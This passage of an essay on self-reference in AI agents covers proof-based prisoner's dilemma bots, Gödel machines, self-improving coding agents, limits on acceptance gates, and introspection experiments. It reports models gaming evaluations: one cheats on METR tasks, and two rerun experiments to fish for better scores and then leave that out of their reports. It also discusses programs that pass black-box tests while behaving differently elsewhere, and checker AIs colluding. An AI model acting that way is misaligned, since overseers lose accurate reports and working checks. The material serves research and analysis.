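The mistake about "what if" that costs the earlier agent five dollars also occurs in the prisoner's dilemma, again through a spurious proof. One program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent if the limit on its proof search is large enough. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect. "I cooperate" would then be false and the whole sentence true, so Löb's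 theorem applies whatever the opponent does.

Of the 78 pairings in the study, 69 have a definite outcome. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an open problem in logic. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof fails. To prove that such an opponent will cooperate, a program has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may need more characters than the program's limit allows. Whether it does depends on the length of the shortest proof that the system has no contradiction of a given length.

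Full access to an opponent's code is rare outside such models, so Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs only partial information. Each program received a signal about which of eight programs it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent allowed only mutual defection. At 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. The jump is this sharp under only one of the two ways of resolving the open cases, but programs still cooperate at high transparency under the other.

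They also proved that transparency does not change the possible outcomes if each player can switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. In black-box testing, for example, a tester sees only a program's answers to certain inputs, so the program can behave well on those inputs and differently on others. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that check each other's work, where cooperation between the systems would be collusion against the people who rely on them.

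### Agents that others model

CooperateBot has no model of itself or of anything else. FairBot and PrudentBot both read its code, but FairBot cooperates with it and PrudentBot exploits it. Self-reference therefore affects CooperateBot through its opponents, whose moves depend on what they can prove about it. Farm animals are in a similar position, since breeders predict how an animal will behave before deciding whether to breed from it.

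CooperateBot does no reasoning that being modelled could obstruct, but being modelled does make its performance harder to explain. In the simulations with full transparency, every population reached full cooperation, and CooperateBot survived in most of them, probably because FairBots made defection unprofitable. On their own, CooperateBots would have been easy for any defector to exploit. A theory of non-reflective agents can therefore leave out reflection when it explains a bacterium in broth, but not when it explains a simple agent whose neighbours reason about it.

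An agent that does reason may need to take its observers into account. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks. If she would show a low card, he can infer that any card she hides is high, and she then loses a dollar. She loses 50 cents on average if she shows low cards, and 25 cents if she never shows a card. To see this, Alice has to think about what she would have done with the other card.

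### What a black box or a rough self-model loses

An agent might avoid these problems by treating itself as a black box whose output it is free to set. It could also use a rough self-model, as people do when they prepare for a conversation by imagining what a reasonable person would say.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent loses nothing by treating itself as a black box. It compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10. A rough self-model is harmless too. A person who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, which is absurd but does not change her choice. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly argues that an agent should not judge an action by what it could infer from having taken it. This favours Wentworth's approach of accounting for "what if" questions before accounting for reflection.

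Demski and Garrabrant reply that most of the difficulty is in separating the agent from the world. The programmer of `universe` did this by marking the one place where the agent's choice enters. If the world contains copies of the agent or accurate predictions of it, the agent has to work out which parts of the world depend on its choice. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests that an agent should reason about a similar agent instead of itself, but the agent then needs to know which agents are similar enough.

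In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends on the agent's reasons, which an agent that treats itself as a black box cannot inspect. An optimistic reinforcement learner crosses safely and does better than the agents that reason about themselves. A pessimistic one crosses only when it explores, gets blown up each time and learns to stay away. Neither learner can tell whether it is the optimistic or the pessimistic one. Similarly, a person who treated her own mind as a black box could not make use of a brain scan that showed an illness affecting her judgement.

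The loss is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. A black-box agent that takes its opponent's move as given will defect. FairBot then finds no proof that the agent will cooperate and defects too, so each gets 1 point instead of 2. A rough self-model can also mislead an agent. The agent may believe it is cooperative, while an opponent that reads its code can see the conditions under which it defects.

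However, an agent can avoid this loss with little self-knowledge. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but the chain ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Each program uses its own code only as input to its opponent, and never has to prove anything about it. The method requires enough computing power to run the opponent, which an agent much smaller than those around it lacks.

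## Programs that rewrite themselves

FairBot and similar programs can refer to their own code but never change it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be an improvement. Nobody has built a practical version. Since 2025, however, several groups have built programs that rewrite much of their own code and use tests instead of proofs to judge the changes.

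### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine acts, receives inputs and collects rewards over a single lifetime. Its utility at any moment is the expected total reward from then on. Its software starts with two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary program for acting in the world, which may perform poorly, and the other searches for proofs about the whole machine.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the rules of probability, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. By Kleene's recursion theorem, including the code causes no regress. The machine then works as follows:

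1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each one proposes a rewrite and builds up a proof about it, using built-in instructions that can only add an axiom, a valid inference or a direct observation of the machine's own memory.
2. After each attempt, the machine checks whether the last line of the proof has the form "carrying out this rewrite at time t gives higher utility than not carrying it out".
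3. If so, and if time t has not yet passed, the machine carries out the rewrite at t. The rewrite can replace everything except data that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs. Even the proof searcher can go.

Suppose the machine will run for 1,000 more steps and is in a set-up phase that earns nothing for the next 600. Pressing a lever would earn 1 point per step, the maximum in this environment, and any rewrite takes 10 steps. If the machine rewrites itself now to press the lever, it earns 990 points. Finishing the set-up phase earns at most 400, and waiting even one step for a different rewrite earns at most 989. If the axioms contain these facts, there is a short proof that rewriting now is best.

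Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is based on this comparison between rewriting now and waiting. If the machine does not carry out the rewrite, it continues searching and may find other rewrites later. A proof that the rewrite is better than not rewriting therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for a better one. The same proof covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate level to improve the process of making improvements. It can even change its goal, but only if the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

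This optimality is relative to the axioms and to the proof searcher the machine starts with. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem needs them to prove only truths. A consistent system can prove falsehoods, as with the agents that each proved that someone else would press the button. The machine also faces the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily justify doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them is good, which the machine cannot in general prove.

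A second difficulty is the time the search takes. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With 16 possible instructions, a program of 25 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁰. If that program takes one second to write the proof, the search could take around 10³⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The search is optimal only in the sense that this factor stays the same as the problems get harder.

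Even a fast searcher would seldom find a proof for the changes that software engineers care about. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a program that runs on a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that helps in one set-up may hinder the program in another. Engineers routinely improve programs without proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's benefit exists, humans cannot do much either.

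### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues automated that method. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing files. Its own code is a programming project like any other, so it can work on itself. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
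2. A separate language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

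where α is its test score and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on an early success.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in the researchers' sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The starting agent had solved 20%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing specific lines and replacing specific strings, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

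Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row shows how much self-improvement contributed. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the later changes added 11 more, a real but smaller part of the gain. The comparison isn't quite even, because the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and this control about $10,000. The archive mattered more than self-improvement, since the score hardly moved without the archive.

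The scores partly reflect the tasks the system used to choose its agents. The 38% on Polyglot comes from 50 tasks, and the same agent solved 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not especially easy for it. Some of the gain was probably luck or a fit to those tasks. On SWE-bench, the model that proposed improvements could read the private tests. The researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no agent that had memorised answers.

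Most of the improvement was nevertheless general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although that run had not used any Polyglot tasks. Giving it a newer language model raised its SWE-bench score to 59.5%, against 19% for the starting agent with the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, beating the starting agent by little more than one point with two other models.

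### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only if it is good for everything that follows. A test score measures how well an agent solves tasks now, which may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this on 60 SWE-bench tasks in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine correlated at only 0.29 with the best result among an agent's descendants.

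Their system rates an agent by pooling the test results of its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 6 and 8. A's own score is higher, but its clade passes 12 of 30 tests (40%) and B's passes 18 of 30 (60%), so the system would favour B as a parent. Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the comparison circular, and found that on the 60 tasks an estimate of this kind correlated at 0.78 with the best result among the descendants.

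Wang and colleagues also proved that someone who knew agents' true clade values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. An agent's true clade value is the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests can be repeated from the same starting point, that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, since the original machine has only one life and its search takes a lot of computation. The system itself can only estimate clade values from descendants that already exist.

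From a starting agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, the new method reached 34, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 32 with more than twice the computing time. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, so the saving in time is the stronger result. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of the benchmark's human-checked version, the new method's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

The resulting agent then attempted 207 tasks from a related benchmark that was not used in its development. It solved 83, compared with 72 for its starting agent and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by human engineers. All three used the same language model.

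### Editing the procedure for improvement

Getting better at programming can make the Darwin Gödel Machine better at improving itself, because it improves itself by changing its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at changing its code as a result. The step that decides what to improve is fixed, so the machine's agents cannot get better at diagnosing their own failures.

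*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program that contains both the code for doing a task and the code for proposing and making changes, and it can edit all of it. On programming tasks, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did clearly better than it at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards for training robots. They also added a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked, without being instructed to.

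Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the improvement procedure itself had got better by moving hyperagents from those two fields to the grading of mathematical proofs. The transferred agents were good at producing better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred code for making improvements rather than the code for doing tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that a program has improved its own ability to improve. The researchers add that it does not show that the process accelerates or can continue without limit.

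Other systems differ in what they change and when. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools in the middle of a task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) also lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in stages that keep the evaluation standard stable for a while. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe that system in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), where they argue that sustained self-improvement needs introspection.

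| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | What it bases changes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its axioms and goal | The clock, the inputs and other data that the hardware controls | Proofs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code: tools, prompts and working procedure | The language models, the tests, the step that proposes improvements, the archive and the choice of parents | An agent's test score |
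| Huxley–Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language models, the tests and the search procedure | Test scores across a clade |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its procedure for improving itself | The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | An agent's test score |

None of the three working systems in the table trains its own language model or sets its own tests.

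### A candidate that defeats its gate

A test can be wrong about whether a change is an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good enough test could avoid such errors. They call the test a gate, meaning a program that receives the code of the current agent and of a proposed replacement, and always halts with "accept" or "reject". A software test suite and a language model that reviews proposals are both gates.

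The gate's decisions should agree with the programs' true scores, which may be impossible to compute. In the simplest case, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A gate is sound if it accepts only replacements with a higher true score than the current program, and complete if it accepts all such replacements. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

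No gate has both. Let the current program output 0, and propose this replacement:

```
def candidate():
    if gate(current, code_of_candidate) == "accept":
        return 0
    return 1
```

The candidate works like `contrary`, with a gate in place of the predictor. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

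A gate could run each candidate for a million steps and accept it if it outputs 1 in that time. Suppose a candidate begins by running this gate on itself, which takes more than a million steps. The gate runs out of time and rejects the candidate. With a little more time the candidate would have output 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate. The proof also works for any true score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is not the same for every program.

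A searcher has an easier job than a gate, because it only needs to find one improvement in a list of proposals if the list contains any. But no searcher can be reliable for every possible list, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list consists of one new program followed by endless copies of the current one, which outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. So if the searcher picks the new program, the program is no improvement, and if it picks a copy or nothing, it misses the only improvement in the list.

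Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses three coins and gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds for every pair of programs. An ordinary program could run the gate on all eight possible results of the tosses and take the majority answer. That answer would always be right, so the program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that relies on a human's answers, because those answers are not the output of a fixed program.

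The Gödel machine is sound, at least if its axioms prove only truths. It never accepts a bad rewrite, but it has to miss some good ones. Suppose the current program searches for a contradiction in the machine's axioms and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the replacement outputs 1 immediately. The replacement is an improvement if and only if the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove that they are, so it keeps the worse program. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

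### Testing within limits

Real tests have time limits and consider a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that these limits make a guarantee possible again, but only for a different score, the bounded score. A program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The searcher runs each proposal for that many steps and returns the first one that beats the current program.

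Suppose the limit is a million steps, the current program outputs 0, and there are three proposals. The first outputs 0 immediately, the second outputs 1 after five million steps, and the third outputs 1 after 400,000 steps. The searcher returns the third. Without the third proposal, the searcher would correctly report that nothing improves the bounded score, even though the second has a higher true score than the current program.

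The self-defeating candidate causes no trouble here. It contains the gate, which takes more than a million steps, so it cannot finish in time. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts testing.

### Rising scores and falling quality

A guarantee about the bounded score can still leave the true score unprotected. With a single task, an accepted program really does output 1, so the true score cannot fall. With several tasks, it can fall in every round. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which each one solves one more task quickly but gives up on another that its predecessor solved slowly. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

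| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that makes no errors by the bounded score accepts all three updates, even though the true score falls from 6 to 3 as the test score rises from 0 to 3. Nothing in the chain refers to itself or tries to fool the gate. The gate misses the loss because it occurs after the time limit. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the test with a longer limit from time to time, which would expose the loss in this example.

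The damage in this model is limited because every task solved in time also counts toward the true score, so the true score can never fall below the test score. Real benchmarks lack this guarantee, since a program can pass a test for the wrong reason or fail in ways the test does not measure.

The published experiments do not show such a decline in coding ability. Agents that improved on one benchmark usually did better on others too, which would be surprising if their real ability had been falling. But the tests cover only coding and a few other skills. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent worse in those respects even as its score rises.

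### What testing gives up

The working systems lack even the guarantee for bounded scores. Their language models answer partly at random and the tests sample only some tasks, so a higher score may be luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine can keep an agent that shows no improvement. It still improves over time because the impossibility results concern acceptance rules that must judge every possible program correctly, and a search can succeed while misjudging many.

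Without proof, the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot know that a change is safe before making it. In the SWE-bench run, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. A program that overwrote itself with each new version would probably have destroyed itself within a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine survives because each new agent is a copy that runs in isolation, and the archive keeps its ancestors. This method works only when mistakes can be undone and tasks can be repeated. Schmidhuber's machine has a single run with no restarts, and proof was meant to let it evaluate a change before making it.

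This history counts against the view that reflection is an obstacle to building self-improving programs. The builders did not need to overcome Löb's theorem, because they never required the agents to prove that their successors were trustworthy. The builders gave up on proof because nobody can work out in advance how a language model will respond to a new tool, which would be true even if Löb's theorem were false.

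The view is more plausible as a claim about theory. A designer should be able to use a general theory of agency to work out which changes an agent can safely make to itself, and the self-defeating candidate shows that no automatic test can settle every case. But the true score can fall without any reflection, because of a gap between what a process selects for and what someone wants from it. The same gap affects bacteria, which will swim towards a chemical they cannot digest. A theory of agents without self-models would have to explain this gap, and builders of self-improving programs would need that explanation too.

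The working systems also avoid the hardest case by leaving the tests outside the program's control. An agent that could rewrite its own tests would have to decide whether the new tests were better. Using the old tests to decide would preserve their blind spots, while using the new ones could let the agent approve almost anything. The Gödel machine uses a proof to judge a new goal by the old one. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its evaluators fixed for a period and then lets them change, which makes progress measurable within each period but leaves open whether the later standards are better than the earlier ones.

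## Language models doing AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems rewrite the code around a language model but not the model itself. Companies that train language models have begun using them to help build the next ones. Their experience is evidence about whether reflection will be central to rapid growth in AI capability, a question Garrabrant raised in 2021.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

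The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. If people built a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

The argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue without people, but it doesn't establish how fast. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to develop, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If every generation requires the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole series takes two years. If each requires twice as much research as the last, every generation still takes 12 months.

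Good's machine doesn't need to know anything about itself, because it can design a successor that works on different principles. Self-reference came in with Yudkowsky, whose writings of 2001 and 2007, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount, describe a "seed AI" that improves its own capacity to improve. The designer is then also the thing it redesigns, so one would expect it to need an understanding of itself. Wentworth's remark in 2021 that reflection would be central to the path to FOOM fits this picture, but it could mean several things:

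- Growth needs AI that can work on the design of AI.
- Growth needs AI with an accurate model of itself.
- Growth needs a solved theory of reflection, one that deals with Löb's theorem and the related obstacles.

### How much of the work AI does

Growth driven by AI improving AI requires, almost by definition, AI that can do AI research. This ability has little to do with reflection, since a system that invents a better training method for another model is reasoning about AI rather than about itself. How much of the research AI can do is still an open question.

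AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, adds that developers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. It also cites estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

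Such measurements are becoming harder to make. METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The model managed tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

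Research consists of many kinds of work, so a single percentage for AI's share of it would hide a lot. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI therefore listed over sixty research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. If coding takes 70% of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the other 30% remains, so the project goes at most about 3.3 times faster.

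The companies themselves also don't claim to have fully automated AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI said that Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Google DeepMind reported in its published description of Gemini 4 Argon that the model had not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

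### Two tests of open-ended research

AI agents already beat human experts at some research tasks where a program can score the result, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. An agent can work on such a task by trial and error, but research also involves coming up with ideas and judging what the experiments show. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on the whole process.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing technique to beat, but no internet access.

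On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and with training time held equal, the part that counted under the rules achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's report left the reruns out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

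The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly copying the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments gave poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models do much better than models from a year earlier would have.

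In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control those characters. The other was how to detect a change in the nature of the data reaching a certain type of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would.

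The agents' papers scored a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own first ideas, but discarded them after small experiments that could not have settled much. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

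Criticism didn't help much either. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but they needed to rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer's accuracy is unknown, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

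Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. But a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures. The models have since improved, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both models and four others fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks from its own work.

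Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering, while Owen and Bye count carrying out ideas as a bottleneck. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if the agents' weak point is deciding how much to trust an experiment. After a few bad results, Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, much as the other agents abandoned their best hypotheses.

An agent that notices it is stuck, or that most of its budget is left, is reflecting in an everyday sense. The agents in both studies lacked some of this ability, and that may well be holding up automated research. But it is the kind of rough self-monitoring a competent project manager does, and no impossibility theorem rules it out. The collaborators on the Kirgis study disagree about whether the deeper cause is poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early idea.

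### What language models know about themselves

If growth needs AI with an accurate self-model, it matters how accurate the self-models of current language models are. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because it could have learned to make them from text in which people describe their own thoughts. A better test is to change something inside the model and check whether its statements about itself change accordingly.

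Anthropic announced an experiment of this kind in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes it in full. It works with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text:

1. Record the activations while the model reads text in capital letters, and subtract those for a comparison text. The difference roughly represents "capitals".
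2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. In some trials, add the recorded difference to the model's activations. In others, add nothing.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the most effective strength and place. In the capitals example, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to capitals or shouting, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

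Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-knowledge. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's answer and then asked about it. The model called the answer an accident. But when they also injected "bread" into the model's activations before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked the answer against a record of what it had been about to say.

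Later work supports a narrower reading of these results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen, detected an injection 54% of the time at the most favourable layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Even this conclusion calls for caution, because under one injection setting Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

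Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, as a detector for anything odd would, even when the instructions asked them to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues also argue that reliable reports would not prove self-monitoring. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's thoughts. The argument is sound for introspection in a demanding sense, but a designer who only wants to know when a model has gone wrong could still use such a rule.

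Language models' ability to detect disturbances injected into their activations has a traceable mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that one open model answers "no" by default when asked whether there was an injection, and that certain early features suppress this answer when they respond to a disturbance. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there had been an injection. After this training, it raised no false alarms but detected only 11% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the part of its activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 64%, with 7% false alarms. Present models may therefore have more information about their own states than they report, and light training could bring it out.

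Models can also learn about themselves from their behaviour. Models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. In another study, a model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on those answers. In comparisons on grammar, models showed no such advantage, so any inside knowledge they have is limited to some tasks.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that training pushes models to develop self-models, whether or not anyone wants them to. An assistant has to predict what users want, which includes what they expect of the assistant, so its picture of the user contains a picture of itself. The argument is plausible and would explain why models so often detect that they are being tested. But the self-model it describes covers how a model appears to others, and to improve its own training, an AI would need an accurate picture of its internal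 workings.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make the fullest case that lasting self-improvement needs a self-model. They start from a puzzle John von Neumann worked on in the late 1940s. A machine that builds other machines usually builds simpler ones, while living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and sometimes more so. Von Neumann thought complexity decays from one generation to the next below a critical size and can grow above it.

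Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, a mechanical form of Kleene's recursion theorem, has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't need to contain a blueprint of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

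Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program ω obtains its own code, runs a simulation of itself for at most T steps, scores the result and writes a modified program:

ω′ = M(V(f(ω)))

Here f is the simulation, V the scoring, M the modification, and T a limit that stops the simulation from running forever. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself from generation to generation only if its first version has this structure, a condition they call the introspection threshold.

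Their main support is a theorem about programs that can edit any part of their own code in any way, work out each edit themselves, and get no copy of their code from outside. Such a program must contain a compact description of its whole body and something that expands the description. In the proof, the program makes an empty edit. The new version must match the old one symbol for symbol, so the program must be able to write out all of its code. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program has to generate the copy from a description.

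The theorem has weaker implications for AI than the conjecture does. The proof assumes that a program changes itself by writing out a complete new version, but a program that overwrites one line in place needs no copy of the other lines. An agent also doesn't need to be able to make every possible edit to improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved even though it could change only its tools and instructions.

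The ban on outside copies matters even more. A language model's code and numerical weights are files on a company's computers, and an AI agent with permission can open them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that such a system needs no built-in self-description, but say it is then not autonomous because it depends on outside support. That is a reasonable definition of autonomy, but it gives no reason to expect slow growth in a laboratory where AI systems do the research and the computers supply the files.

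Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove a converse, that a program with the right structure can eventually turn into any other program. In the proof, the program counts through every possible text until it reaches the desired one. Reaching a particular program of 100 binary digits this way could take around 10³⁰ steps, so the result does not show that the program would find improvements. They also say that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

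They judge that language models have only some of what the threshold requires:

| Ability | What it involves | Their assessment of present models |
|---|---|---|
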